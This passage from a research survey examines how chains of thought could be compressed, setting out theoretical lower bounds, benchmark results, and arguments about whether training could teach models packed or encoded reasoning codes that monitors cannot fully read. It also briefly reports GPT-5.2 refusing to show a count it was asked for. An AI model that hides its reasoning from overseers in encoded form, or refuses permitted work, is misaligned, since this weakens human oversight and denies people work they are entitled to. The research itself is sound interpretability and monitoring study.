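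1. The model sees the question, a full written chain of thought, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. A mask stops the answer from reading the written reasoning, so anything useful in it has to pass through the positions of the abstract tokens. In the first round the abstract tokens are random, and in later rounds the model writes them itself.
2. The written reasoning disappears. The model writes abstract tokens from the question alone, and then trains on this sequence together with the correct answer.

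After the two exercises, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, with another language model grading its answers. Only the first exercise needs written reasoning for the training problems. Reinforcement learning without the two exercises left Qwen3-8B slightly worse than before.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B had these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens, including the answer |
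|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Steps gradually deleted | 88.6% | 169 |
| Identical pause tokens before the answer | 78.6% | 142 |
| Abstract tokens, before reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, after reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |

The abstract version used 11.6 times fewer tokens than the written one and was 1.8 points less accurate. It used 10.8 times fewer tokens with Qwen3-4B and 10.4 times fewer with Granite 4.0 Micro, a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM, and the accuracy of both models was within 1.4 points of their accuracy with the written version. With Qwen3-32B, it used 11.0 times fewer tokens and was 0.4 points less accurate.

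Each abstract token is one of 64, so it carries at most 6 bits, about a third of what an ordinary Qwen token can carry and too little to name an arbitrary two-digit number. This compression therefore doesn't come from fitting more information into each token. A full trace of 128 tokens can carry up to 768 bits, about as much as 45 ordinary tokens can, but in practice it carries less because the model uses one of the 64 tokens far more than the rest.

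The training also doesn't force results into the choice of tokens. Ramji and colleagues state the limit on what can pass from the written reasoning to the answer as

$$I(C;Y \mid X,Z) \le I(C;H_Z \mid X,Z)$$

where $C$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the answer, $X$ the question, $Z$ the abstract tokens and $H_Z$ the model's internal vectors at their positions. Both sides take the tokens as given, so the formula describes what passes through the vectors on top of anything the tokens reveal. In the first round the tokens are random and carry no information at all about the reasoning, yet the answer can still draw on the vectors above them.

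When the trained model is in use, it has no written reasoning to put into those vectors, so they depend only on the question and the abstract tokens. The trace's tokens could then help by carrying results back to the first layer, a few bits at a time, or by serving as filler that gives the model more positions for parallel work.

Ramji and colleagues varied the size of the abstract-token vocabulary from 1 to 512. A vocabulary of one token can't carry any information, so it works purely as filler. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several texts, scores rose steadily as the vocabulary grew from one token to 64, then fell. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 90.6% to 82.8% when they shuffled the tokens of each finished trace, and to 84.6% when they cut the trace off after 32 tokens.

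The choice and order of the tokens therefore affect the model's performance, but this doesn't show that the tokens store intermediate results. A model trained only on orderly traces may do badly after a shuffled one because the order is unfamiliar. The tokens could also record only something general, such as the type of problem. A trace from a different problem of the same type would be a better test, because it would look normal but any results it stored would be wrong.

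The gain over models without any trace is also smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Before reinforcement learning, the model using abstract tokens scored 2.2 points, or 11 problems, higher than the one trained on answers alone, and slightly lower than the one trained with gradual deletion, which uses no special tokens. Reinforcement learning then added 2.8 points, the same as it added for written reasoning. Ramji and colleagues don't report what it would have added to a model trained on answers alone.

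Some of the reasoning may also have moved into the answer. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the abstract version scored 24.4% with an average of 3,438 tokens, compared with 25.6% and 9,343 tokens for written reasoning. The trace was capped at 128 tokens, so at least 3,310 of the 3,438 were ordinary text, and the model was evidently still writing out its working after the trace. Even on MATH-500, the answer-only model averaged 394 tokens per problem, far more than it takes to state a result.

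Abstract-CoT looks more like internalising with the help of extra positions than like packing. It may involve some packing too, but nobody has yet identified an intermediate result in an abstract token.

### Methods with more room per step

If a shortage of bits were the main obstacle, merging should be much easier for methods that pass on whole vectors. *Think Silently, Think Fast* describes one such method, CoLaR, which merges the vectors of several consecutive tokens into one. The number of tokens merged varies at random during training, and an added output layer learns to predict the next merged vector. *CoLT* (2026) builds on the idea that a chain of thought mainly has to preserve its critical results. Its model produces small bundles of vectors, which a separate decoder expands back into text.

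These vectors have far more room than a token, but training still has to guide what the model puts in them. *SIM-CoT* (2025) compares three training signals for reasoning in vectors. Of the earlier methods, Coconut learns from the final answer, and CODI learns to imitate a whole written chain. *SIM-CoT* gives the model a signal for every step, and reports that this makes training more stable. That fits the results with discrete codes, where the only clear case of packing, the digit and carry in a single latent token, came from the experiment in which the researchers supplied the correct content of every token.

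## Finding how short a chain of thought can get

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that, for an idealised language model, some problems need a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to the length of the input, however the model was trained. Experiments that merge or delete written steps can't establish such a limit, because better training might shorten the chain further.

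### A limit on what each step can take in

The idealised model is the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Take the text so far, meaning the input plus any reasoning already written, and cut it at any point into a prefix and a suffix. To choose the next token, a BAPO can use the whole suffix, but only two things from the prefix: a summary of a bits, and b individual tokens that it looks up by attention. As a formula:

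$$\text{next token} = h\big(f(x_1 \dots x_k),\ G,\ x_{k+1} \dots x_n,\ k\big)$$

Here f produces the summary, G is the set of at most b looked-up tokens, and k is the position of the cut. The choice of which tokens to look up can depend on the suffix, but the summary can't, because earlier positions in a transformer can't attend to later ones. A BAPO solves a problem only if it gives the right output for every possible cut. The functions f and h can be arbitrarily complicated, so the model leaves out the limited depth of a forward pass and captures only the flow of information.

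Some problems depend on every input and are still easy for a BAPO. A one-bit summary is enough to decide whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, because all that matters about the prefix is whether its own count is odd or even. Majority, the problem of deciding whether the ones outnumber the zeros, is harder. The suffix could change the answer, so the summary has to convey how many ones the prefix contains, which takes about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs.

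An ordinary token can hold 16.6 bits, which is more than enough for this count. But the count has to get across the cut before the BAPO can write it down. If the summary has only one bit, a single step can't produce the right count for every list. A chain of thought avoids this problem by counting one input at a time, which takes 1,000 tokens. Each step needs one more input and the previous count, which is always in the suffix because it is the newest token.

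This argument requires *a* to stay constant as the input grows. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the BAPO, proves that a summary of log2 *n* bits, rounded up, is enough to solve majority for *n* inputs in a single step. A BAPO with *a* = 10 would therefore need no chain of thought for 1,000 inputs. The design of a transformer doesn't rule this out, since the vectors at each position contain thousands of numbers. The claim that real models have a small, fixed bandwidth is therefore a hypothesis about what they learn in training.

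The evidence comes from tests of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models answering without reasoning. With 200 inputs, none beat random guessing on majority or the other problems that are hard for a BAPO, but most did well on the easy ones. They were also much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive. Schnabel and colleagues don't know what causes the limit. A newer model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more lookups without writing anything, may have higher bandwidth.

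### The pigeonhole proof

The proof is easiest to follow with a one-bit summary and, to begin with, no attention. Consider three prefixes, 111, 011 and 001. One bit has only two values, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two of the prefixes must have the same summary. Suppose 111 and 011 share a summary, and add the suffix 001 to both. The list 111001 has four ones out of six, which is a majority, while 011001 has only three, which is not. But the BAPO receives the same summary and the same suffix for both lists, so it gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. The suffix 001 also works if 111 and 001 share a summary, and the suffix 011 works if 011 and 001 do.

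With attention, the BAPO could read one of the bits that differ. Tomlinson and colleagues prevent this by mixing decoy bits into the prefix, with equal numbers of zeros and ones so that the majority doesn't change. How strongly a BAPO attends to a prefix token depends on the token's value, its position and the suffix, but not on the rest of the prefix, so someone who knows the BAPO can work out which positions it will attend to and put decoys there.

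Each token in a chain of thought is added to the suffix and may change what the BAPO attends to. But the BAPO has received the same information about both lists so far, so it writes the same token for each. Its next lookups are then predictable too, and more decoys can absorb them. This continues until the BAPO gives the same final answer for both lists.

The trick fails only when the list has no room for more decoys. With a one-bit summary and one lookup per step, each token in the chain uses up at most 12 decoys (a 0 and a 1 for each combination of two summaries and three suffixes). A chain that is short enough compared with the list always leaves room, so the chain has to grow in proportion to the list to avoid the error.

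The proofs for the other two problems also rely on decoys:

- In triplet matching, the input is a list of numbers, and the question is whether any two of the earlier numbers add up with the last one to a multiple of some fixed m. Tomlinson and colleagues choose a + 1 possible last numbers and give each one its own pair that would complete a match. They can include or leave out each pair, which gives 2^(a+1) prefixes, twice as many as the summary can tell apart.
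- In reachability, the input is a list of one-way connections between nodes, and the question is whether a route leads from one given node to another. They lay out separate paths side by side and swap connections between neighbouring paths, which changes where each path ends. The number of possible swaps again exceeds the number of summaries.

The proportion can be tiny. For majority, the construction guarantees a chain of about

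$$\frac{n}{2^{2a+2}\, b}$$

tokens. For 1,000 inputs and one lookup per step, that is about 62 tokens if the summary has one bit, 15 if it has two, and 4 if it has three. With four bits it is less than one token, so the proof no longer guarantees anything at this size, even though the known one-step solution takes ten bits. Tomlinson and colleagues were interested in how the chain grows and didn't try to get the best constant, so the true minimum may be much higher.

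### Chains that are long enough

A lower bound is more useful alongside a chain that is known to work. For each problem, Tomlinson and colleagues describe a procedure and count its tokens:

| Problem | Proven minimum grows with | Shortest known chain grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, n bits | n | n log n |
| Triplet matching, n numbers | n | n |
| Reachability, n nodes and m connections | m | n² |
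| Pointer chasing, κ lookups | not established | κ |

For triplet matching, the chain goes through the numbers one by one and records which partner each would need and whether that partner is in the list. For reachability, it repeatedly lists the nodes visited and the nodes still to explore. The two bounds agree when nearly every pair of nodes has a connection, because m is then close to n², but they differ in sparser networks.

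These procedures work in a stricter version of the model, which closes a loophole in the original. In the original, a BAPO could copy the entire input into its chain of thought. Any cut would then leave a complete copy in the prefix or the suffix, and because f and h have unlimited computing power, the BAPO could answer any yes-or-no question after n + 1 tokens, even one that no computer can solve. In the stricter version, a BAPO with the same limits must be able to compute the summary. The lower bounds hold in both versions.

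Pointer chasing, the random-table problem in which a model starts at one entry and follows the table from entry to entry, is the exception to linear growth. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that no single step with fixed bandwidth can do this once the number of lookups is large enough. But a model that writes down each result needs only one token per lookup. Ten lookups take ten tokens whether the table has 100 entries or 10,000, because each step reads only one entry. The proof doesn't show that all ten tokens are necessary, so a model that can do several lookups per pass could write fewer.

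Other problems need much longer chains. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) operations, and a forward pass takes about n², a transformer's chain of thought needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens to solve it. Otherwise, running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. This bound isn't useful for majority, which takes only about n operations.

### Tokens that could hold any number

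The upper bound for majority is n log n rather than n because Tomlinson and colleagues limit the alphabet, the set of tokens available for the chain of thought. The alphabet can grow only in proportion to the number of different input tokens. In majority the inputs are zeros and ones, so the chain has to write each count with a handful of symbols. For 1,000 inputs, each count takes ten tokens, and the whole chain takes about 10,000.

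They make this assumption because an alphabet that could grow without limit would have a separate token for every count, giving each token unlimited capacity. A real vocabulary lies between the two cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chain can write any count up to 99,999 as a single token, so 1,000 inputs take about 1,000 tokens. For a list of a million, some counts would need two tokens.

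Bigger tokens remove the factor of log n, but for a model with fixed bandwidth, the chain for majority must still grow at least as fast as the input. The lower-bound proof doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet. The BAPO writes the same chain for both lists because it has received the same information from each, and this is true however much a token can store.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, using a different idealisation, in which each attention head reads exactly one position. They prove that several problems need chains whose length is at least proportional to the input length, even when the chain's vocabulary is allowed to grow. One of these problems is deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even, which a BAPO can do in one step. The minimum length therefore depends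 on which limitations of real transformers the theory captures, and neither theory captures all of them.

### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues also measured how many tokens two reasoning models, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used on the three problems. They tested sizes from 5 to 101, with 250 yes and 250 no cases per size. In each majority list, the numbers of 1s and 0s were as close as possible, differing by one.

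With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing as the problems grew. Reasoning can't be switched off in Gemini, but its accuracy also collapsed with the smallest available budget of 128 tokens. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every effort level, and its token use grew roughly in line with problem size. Its token use levelled off when the task was to find the largest number in a list, which is easy for a BAPO.

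Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, and still got about a quarter of the largest majority problems wrong. For majority, a running count with one token per input would take about 100 tokens, so Gemini used 80 to 90 times as many. For triplet matching, two tokens per number would take about 200 tokens, and Gemini used more than 40 times that.

To test shorter chains of thought, the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. For triplet matching and reachability, 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on larger problems. With 200 words, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect even at size 101. Tomlinson and colleagues take the failures to mean that 50 and 100 words were below the minimum needed. But GPT-5.2 could also have failed because it used a longer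 method than necessary, and a lower bound has to hold for every method.

The test of visible reasoning largely failed on the majority task. GPT-5.2 often gave a wrong total without showing a count, or refused to count step by step. In one case it declined to show the count but still gave the correct number of ones. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI has trained or instructed the model not to reveal its reasoning.

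The linear growth in tokens fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the models need that many tokens. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) finds that, on mazes, the length of the reasoning depends on how different a problem is from the training data rather than on how much computation it takes. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three reasoning models wrote more as puzzles became more complex, but past a certain point they wrote less, even though they had plenty of room to write more. The word limits are better evidence because they change the length directly.

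### A threshold for each question

Most questions don't come in sizes from 5 to 101. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, instead estimated how many tokens a model needs for each individual maths question. They tried 31 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 500 questions from each of three test sets. Most of the prompts asked for shorter reasoning in some way, such as a word limit, bullet points or no spaces. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro Math:

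| Instruction | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 42% | 10 | 48% | 8 |
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 | 81% | 324 |
| The same, but be concise | 80% | 415 | 78% | 227 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% | 222 | 77% | 130 |
| Don't use proper grammar | 79% | 189 | 77% | 173 |
| Abbreviate words | 74% | 276 | 77% | 220 |
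| Respond in Chinese | 75% | 326 | 76% | 311 |

When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, almost all the prompts lay close to a single curve. They conclude that length matters far more than style, but there are clear exceptions. GPT-4o wrote 87 more tokens with abbreviated words than with ungrammatical English, but was five points less accurate. Abbreviations such as "ntgrs" probably split into more tokens than the full words. Llama 3.3 70B scored 63% with 304 tokens of numbers and equations, and 70% with 194 tokens of bullet points.

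A successful packed code would show up as a point well above this curve, because it would achieve the same accuracy with far fewer tokens. None of the 31 prompts produced one. But they all called for styles that the models already knew from human text. A prompt can't teach a model a new code, so the curve doesn't show what training could achieve.

Lee and colleagues explain the curve with a threshold for each question, which they call its token complexity. They hypothesize that the model answers correctly if its response has at least that many tokens and wrongly if it has fewer. For one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and the responses to only two of the 31 prompts did not fit this pattern. Across models and test sets, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90 to 97% of responses as right or wrong.

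That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a length threshold. The researchers chose each threshold to fit the same 31 responses they then tested it on. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, also fits the rule perfectly without showing any effect of length. The threshold is a minimum only for these prompts, so a model with different training might have a lower one.

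### Estimating the room for compression

If the thresholds are right, a model reaches its best accuracy with the fewest tokens by using exactly the threshold number on each question. For GPT-4o on MATH-500, that averages 172 tokens, compared with 635 when the model thinks step by step. Across all models and test sets, chains of thought could be 2.6 to 11.2 times shorter, while asking the model to be concise makes them only 1.2 to 1.5 times shorter.

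Much of this gap comes from the calculation's use of information that isn't available in advance, rather than from denser reasoning. Many questions need no written reasoning, and the calculation lets the model answer these immediately. It also spends no tokens on questions that the model got wrong with every prompt. Lee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an immediate answer and let it reason only if that answer was wrong. With a perfect checker, the results came close to the theoretical limit. When they relied on the model's own confidence instead, there was little improvement.

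### Constant factors and packing

The BAPO bounds allow a chain of ten tokens per input or one token for every ten inputs, since both lengths are proportional to n. Tomlinson and colleagues note that models use many more tokens than the bounds require.

In one example that Tomlinson and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.2 did count step by step. For each input, it wrote the bit, the number of ones so far and the number of inputs so far, separated by punctuation. Trimming could reduce this to one count per input. To shorten the chain further, the model would have to count several inputs before writing anything, which is internalising. If it looked up ten inputs per step, it could write every tenth count and finish 1,000 inputs in about 100 tokens. As in the random-table example, packing the skipped counts into the same token would not save any more tokens.

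Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a list of up to 500 bits has an odd or even number of ones, writing out only every k-th intermediate result. The models succeeded for k up to about three. Filler dots helped much less than written results, even when there were far more dots than inputs.

Packing helps when later steps need several results at once, as they do in reachability. Tomlinson and colleagues construct a packed chain for this problem, in which each token records the node the search is exploring, another node, whether the search has visited that other node, and whether it still has to explore it. With 101 nodes there are 101 × 101 × 2 × 2, or 40,804, combinations, which take 15.3 bits and would fit in one ordinary token. Using a separate token for each of the four values would make the chain four times as long.

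The saving doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is large enough to write each record as a single token in networks of up to 158 nodes. Beyond that, each record needs at least two tokens. In both cases, the worst-case length of the chain grows with the square of the number of nodes.

These bounds therefore allow a tenfold reduction on a fixed set of questions, but they rule out capping reasoning at a fixed length as inputs grow. For example, the 128 abstract tokens that Ramji and colleagues allow would be too few for majority on long enough inputs if the model couldn't also reason in its answer. Most tests of shortened reasoning wouldn't reveal this, because their questions have no natural way to be made larger. Tomlinson and colleagues recommend testing compression methods on the same problem at several input sizes, which would show whether the reduction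 persists as the problem grows.

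## What training would have to discover

Tomlinson and colleagues hand-designed the code that puts two nodes and two yes-or-no answers into each token of their packed chain for reachability. Zhu and colleagues gave their model the correct content of every latent token during training. A model trained with a length penalty gets neither kind of help and would have to find a code by trial and error.

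### Four abilities that depend on one another

Suppose again that "harbour" stands for 42 and 126, the two results in (17 + 25) × 3. Before this code can shorten a chain of thought without spoiling the answers, the model has to learn four things:

1. It has to compute both results in one forward pass, because it writes nothing in between.
2. It needs a code, meaning a consistent choice of token for each pair of results it may have to write.
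3. A later pass has to turn "harbour" back into 42 or 126, in a low enough layer to calculate with the number.
4. The scheme has to survive sampling, so the model has to detect wrong tokens or make them very rare.

Computing several results in one pass is useful even without the other abilities. GPT-6 Astra can already do about four or five hops before it writes anything, and any model that can do two steps at once can leave the first out of its text. But writing a code and reading it are useful only together, and a model can't practise tolerating errors in a code it doesn't have yet.

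### The chicken-and-egg argument

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. If the model writes "harbour" before it can read the word as 42 and 126, later passes can't get either result from the text, so the answer is probably wrong and training makes "harbour" less likely. But if the model never writes "harbour", training can't reward it for reading the word well.

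The same network writes and reads the tokens, so the two skills can develop together, as someone noted in reply to Roger. But they would still have to succeed together by chance before the reward could favour either.

This illustration uses invented numbers to compare a new code with leaving out stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

| | New code | Leaving out stop words |
|---|---|---|
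| How often the model tries it | Once in 10,000 samples | Once in 10 samples |
| How often it then reads the result correctly | Once in 100 | 99 times in 100 |
| How often it pays off | Once in a million samples | About once in 10 samples |

*Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) trained small reasoning models for 150 steps, with a batch size of 128 and 16 attempts per problem, or at most 307,200 attempts. A run of that size would probably never reward the new code, but it would reward leaving out stop words about 30,000 times.

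Rarity is only part of the difficulty, because the failures count too. For every attempt in which the model reads the new code correctly, there are 99 in which it doesn't. If those attempts end in wrong answers, training pushes the code below its starting rate of one in 10,000. To gain from the code, the model needs

$$q + \lambda s > p$$

where $p$ is its accuracy with the results written out, $q$ is its accuracy with the code, $\lambda$ is the penalty per token and $s$ is the number of tokens saved. Writing "harbour" instead of "42, 126" saves two tokens if the comma counts as one. At the penalty of 0.005 per token used in *Selective Latent Thinking*, that is worth 0.01. If the model is right 99% of the time with written results, it must be right more than 98% of the time with the code. In a longer solution with twenty such codes, the saving rises to 0.2, but a single misreading could ruin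 the answer, so the model would have to read each code correctly about 98.8% of the time.

A misread code doesn't always ruin the answer, since a later pass might work out 42 and 126 again from the question. But then the token conveyed nothing, and the model could leave it out. The length penalty would therefore favour internalising, which needs no code. Deleting text is also much easier to discover than a code, and Llama-3.2-1B learned to do it within 50 training steps. Work that deliberately trained models for encoded reasoning has also reported exploration as an obstacle.

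### Teaching models an unfamiliar code

Roger also tried to teach models new codes directly. He trained Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized internal Anthropic models on encoded text without translations. The code maps each letter to a random name and joins the names together. The training was supervised, so the models learned from the correct next token at every position rather than from one reward per attempt.

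The models remained poor at predicting the encoded text. Even when he trained them on encoded questions with encoded answers, their answers were mostly gibberish once decoded. They did much better with codes that are common on the internet, such as base64 (which writes computer data as letters and digits) and random permutations of the alphabet. Adding translation pairs, the same content in both forms, also helped with the unfamiliar codes, and Zhu and colleagues' model had similar help.

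Roger's experiments were quick and small, with 40 passes over 80,000 sequences of about 50 tokens each. He says he didn't run them carefully and that larger training runs might give different results. Readers suggested that the joined-up names might be tokenised badly, but he had found that models did much better with base64 and with text that had a space after every character, which are tokenised about as badly or worse. He remains unsure why the names were so hard.

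The name code is also an odd stand-in for packing. It uses at least one token per letter, whereas an ordinary token covers four or five characters, so it is several times less dense than English. It therefore tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar code rather than a compact one. One reader proposed a fairer test that would replace each token with another by a fixed rule. Roger would be very surprised if training couldn't find that mapping, at least when it is the best strategy, because the model only has to rearrange its token vectors. He had avoided this shortcut by training each model on several codes at once, with a label for each code. But swapping tokens one for one doesn't make the text denser either.

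Reinforcement learning would make the task harder in one respect, because nobody would supply the encoded text. Training would probably not produce translation pairs either, since a length penalty discourages writing the same thing twice. Roger concedes that a gradual change might help, with some parts of a chain in words and others in code. Results from Su and colleagues also support this idea, since their models did far better with codes followed by words than with codes alone.

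Some algorithms learn to translate between two languages without any translation pairs, and Roger considers this perhaps the most relevant positive result. But researchers usually test them on human languages, where matching individual words gives the algorithm a good start. No single word matches a token that stands for two results at once. Roger expects that a language for thoughts that are difficult to express in English would be the hardest to learn.

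### How much reinforcement learning can teach

A new code also takes information to specify, and reinforcement learning supplies little of it. Roger guesses that DeepSeek-V3, the result of ordinary pretraining, can't be compressed much below 10 gigabytes, and that about one megabyte of transcripts would be enough to convey what reinforcement learning added to turn it into the reasoning model R1-Zero. By his account both stages took roughly 10^24 calculations, so reinforcement learning added about 10,000 times less information per calculation.

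Another commenter doubted that this is the right comparison, because the transcripts come from a model that has already learned the skill. Copying a skill from good examples may take much less information than discovering it.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token. That limit falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and it is perhaps 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the context makes the next token fairly predictable. As a check, Ord divides the storage in GPT-4's weights, which he estimates at about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 training tokens, and also gets 3 bits per token.

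In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, each attempt yields at most one bit of information. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token.

These are upper limits, as Ord stresses, and a model may learn less. A scoring rule with partial credit can also provide more than one bit. For example, a length penalty gives different scores to correct answers of different lengths. But the extra information is about which attempts were short, so the model mainly learns what it can leave out.

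The amount of information in a code is not prohibitive. For example, a code that assigns a token to each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, with no pattern, takes about 16.6 bits per pair. That is 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, about 2% of Roger's megabyte. At one bit per attempt, learning the code would take at least 166,000 attempts, even if every bit went into it.

However, Ord notes that an attempt yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. An event that happens once in a million attempts yields about 0.00002 bits per attempt. At that rate, the same code would take nearly 8 billion attempts to learn, although each attempt would yield more if the model began to use the code more often.

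Ord's ceiling also doesn't strictly apply to a code, because it limits only what the model can learn about its tasks. Any assignment of tokens to pairs will work if the model uses it consistently, so which token stands for which pair could be left to chance. The reward would still have to reinforce each entry in the code, which would take at least 10,000 successes unless the code has a pattern that the model can extend to new pairs.

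Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in narrow areas rather than broad new abilities. If so, a packed code is most likely to appear in a type of problem that training repeats very often, such as one family of calculations, and the model may not use the code on other problems.

According to one reply to Roger, a larger training run of 10^27 calculations could learn a new language, assuming that reinforcement learning is 100 times less efficient than pretraining and spends a tenth as much of its effort on new ways of thinking. With Roger's ratio of 10,000 instead of 100, the estimate rises to 10^29. Roger adds, in an argument he calls hand-wavy, that learning a code probably takes many updates in sequence, and that more hardware doesn't shorten the wait for each long attempt to finish.

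### Codes that come naturally to a model

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Roger had tested the wrong kind of code. The worry is that some encoding suits a model better than English does, and that training would lead directly to it. Roger's code used random names for letters, which nobody expects reinforcement learning to settle on.

Roger accepts that his experiments can't rule out that some codes are easy for models to learn. The models didn't easily learn arbitrary codes, so he thinks a typical code is harder to learn than he would otherwise have assumed. If they had, that would have suggested that some codes are extremely easy. He asked for an example of a code that is absent from pretraining and that models learn without translations.

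Ruthenis suggested a sequence of changes instead of a single code. A model might start by switching languages between sentences, then use metaphors and multilingual puns, and later build new words from pieces of several languages. Each piece would evoke the right idea through associations the model already has. This avoids the chicken-and-egg problem, because the model can read each new form the first time it writes one. Roger found the example moderately convincing. As a model sees more improvised words, it could get better at reading them, which would let it write stranger ones.

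Small changes are much easier to find than a complete code. Suppose the model tries a small change once in 100 samples and reads it correctly nine times in ten. The change succeeds about once in 111 samples, and after training makes it common, the next change can build on it. An ordinary training run could find even ten changes in a row, provided that each version works at least as well as the one before.

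In some cases, the result would be packing. In long multiplication, 3 × 7 gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2, and the number 21 already contains both. If every two-digit number has its own token, a model that writes "21" and reads its digits separately is using a packed code that it had from the start. A model could also shorten "42, 126" to "42126". A tokeniser that splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left would turn this into "421" and "26", so neither token would match either result. A person could still work out what it meant.

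It is much harder to see how small changes could lead to "harbour", since nothing in ordinary text connects that word with 42 and 126. A model could define the word first, as people do when they write "let x be the total", and then interpret it right away. But the definition would have to include both results, so it would shorten later mentions of them without packing them into one token when they first appear.

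The tokeniser also blocks some of the small changes. An abbreviation may split into more tokens than the full word, in which case a length penalty would discourage it.

Roger thinks such changes would take a very long time to produce text that an untrained copy of the model couldn't follow. He predicted, with 70% confidence, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would understand the topics of at least 99% of chains of thought from ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026, unless someone had deliberately made them harder to read. Ruthenis replied that a model can understand the general subject but miss crucial details. The prediction could therefore hold even if models packed several steps into one token, because a monitor might recognise a calculation about prices without recovering the numbers. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, already sees what looks like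 an internal language in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though odd wording alone doesn't show that a token holds several results.

### What each penalty charges for

Whether a code is worth finding depends on how training charges for text. With a simple length penalty, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha T$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is the price of each. A token costs the same whether it holds one result, three results or none. If a model can fit more into a token, the extra content is free, so this penalty rewards density.

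Massoli and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm AI Research, propose charging for information instead. They start from the conditional information bottleneck, which asks for a chain of thought that maximises

$$I(Z;Y \mid X) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Z$ is the chain of thought and $Y$ is the correct answer. The left-hand term is the information the chain gives about the answer beyond what the question already gives. The right-hand term is the information the chain shares with the question, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The older information bottleneck assumes that later computation can't access the question directly. In a transformer it can, so Massoli and colleagues give the chain no credit for repeating the question.

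Taken literally, the left-hand term is always zero in their setting, because they assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. In practice they replace this term with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, which measures whether the model found the answer. They can't calculate the other term exactly, so they use an upper bound on it. After they leave the remaining randomness of the model's output to the training algorithm, the reward becomes

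$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Q(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

$Q$ is the probability that a second language model gives each token, based on the chain so far but not the question. Training never changes this model. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so a predictable token gets almost no penalty and a surprising one gets a large penalty.

Massoli and colleagues prove that the length penalty is a special case. If $Q$ gives all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, the penalty for each token is $\beta \log V$, so the total is a length penalty with $\alpha = \beta \log V$. For a vocabulary of 100,000, a length penalty therefore penalizes every token as if it carried 16.6 bits, the most a token can carry.

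The difference matters for a code like "harbour". Suppose that when a new number appears, the second model assigns equal probability to all numbers of the same length, whether one, two or three digits. It assigns a probability of 1 to the correct result after an equals sign, and one in a million to "harbour". Each symbol takes one bit to encode, as does repeating the 42.

| Text | Tokens | Surprise in bits |
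|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42, 42 × 3 = 126 | 11 | 22.6 |
| 42, 126 | 3 | 17.6 |
| 126 | 1 | 10.0 |
| harbour | 1 | 19.9 |

The length penalty for "harbour" is a third of that for "42, 126". The information penalty is larger for "harbour", so under it the model would do better to write the two numbers. These estimates are rough, but their order should hold for any code the second model doesn't know. Both penalties are no larger for "126" than for "harbour", so neither discourages internalising.

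Many training runs with a length penalty also include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. This term discourages unfamiliar codes too, though it may be too weak to prevent them.

Massoli and colleagues compared the two penalties on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using versions with nearly the same average length over five benchmarks. The version trained with the information penalty scored 49.9% with 5,113 tokens, and the one trained with the length penalty scored 46.0% with 5,224. On another small model, DLER-1.5B, the information penalty was ahead by 1.6 points. The information penalty also made phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" less frequent. On DeepScaleR, they fell from 12.2 to 7.5 per thousand tokens, although that comparison used a different length-penalty version, which wrote longer answers.

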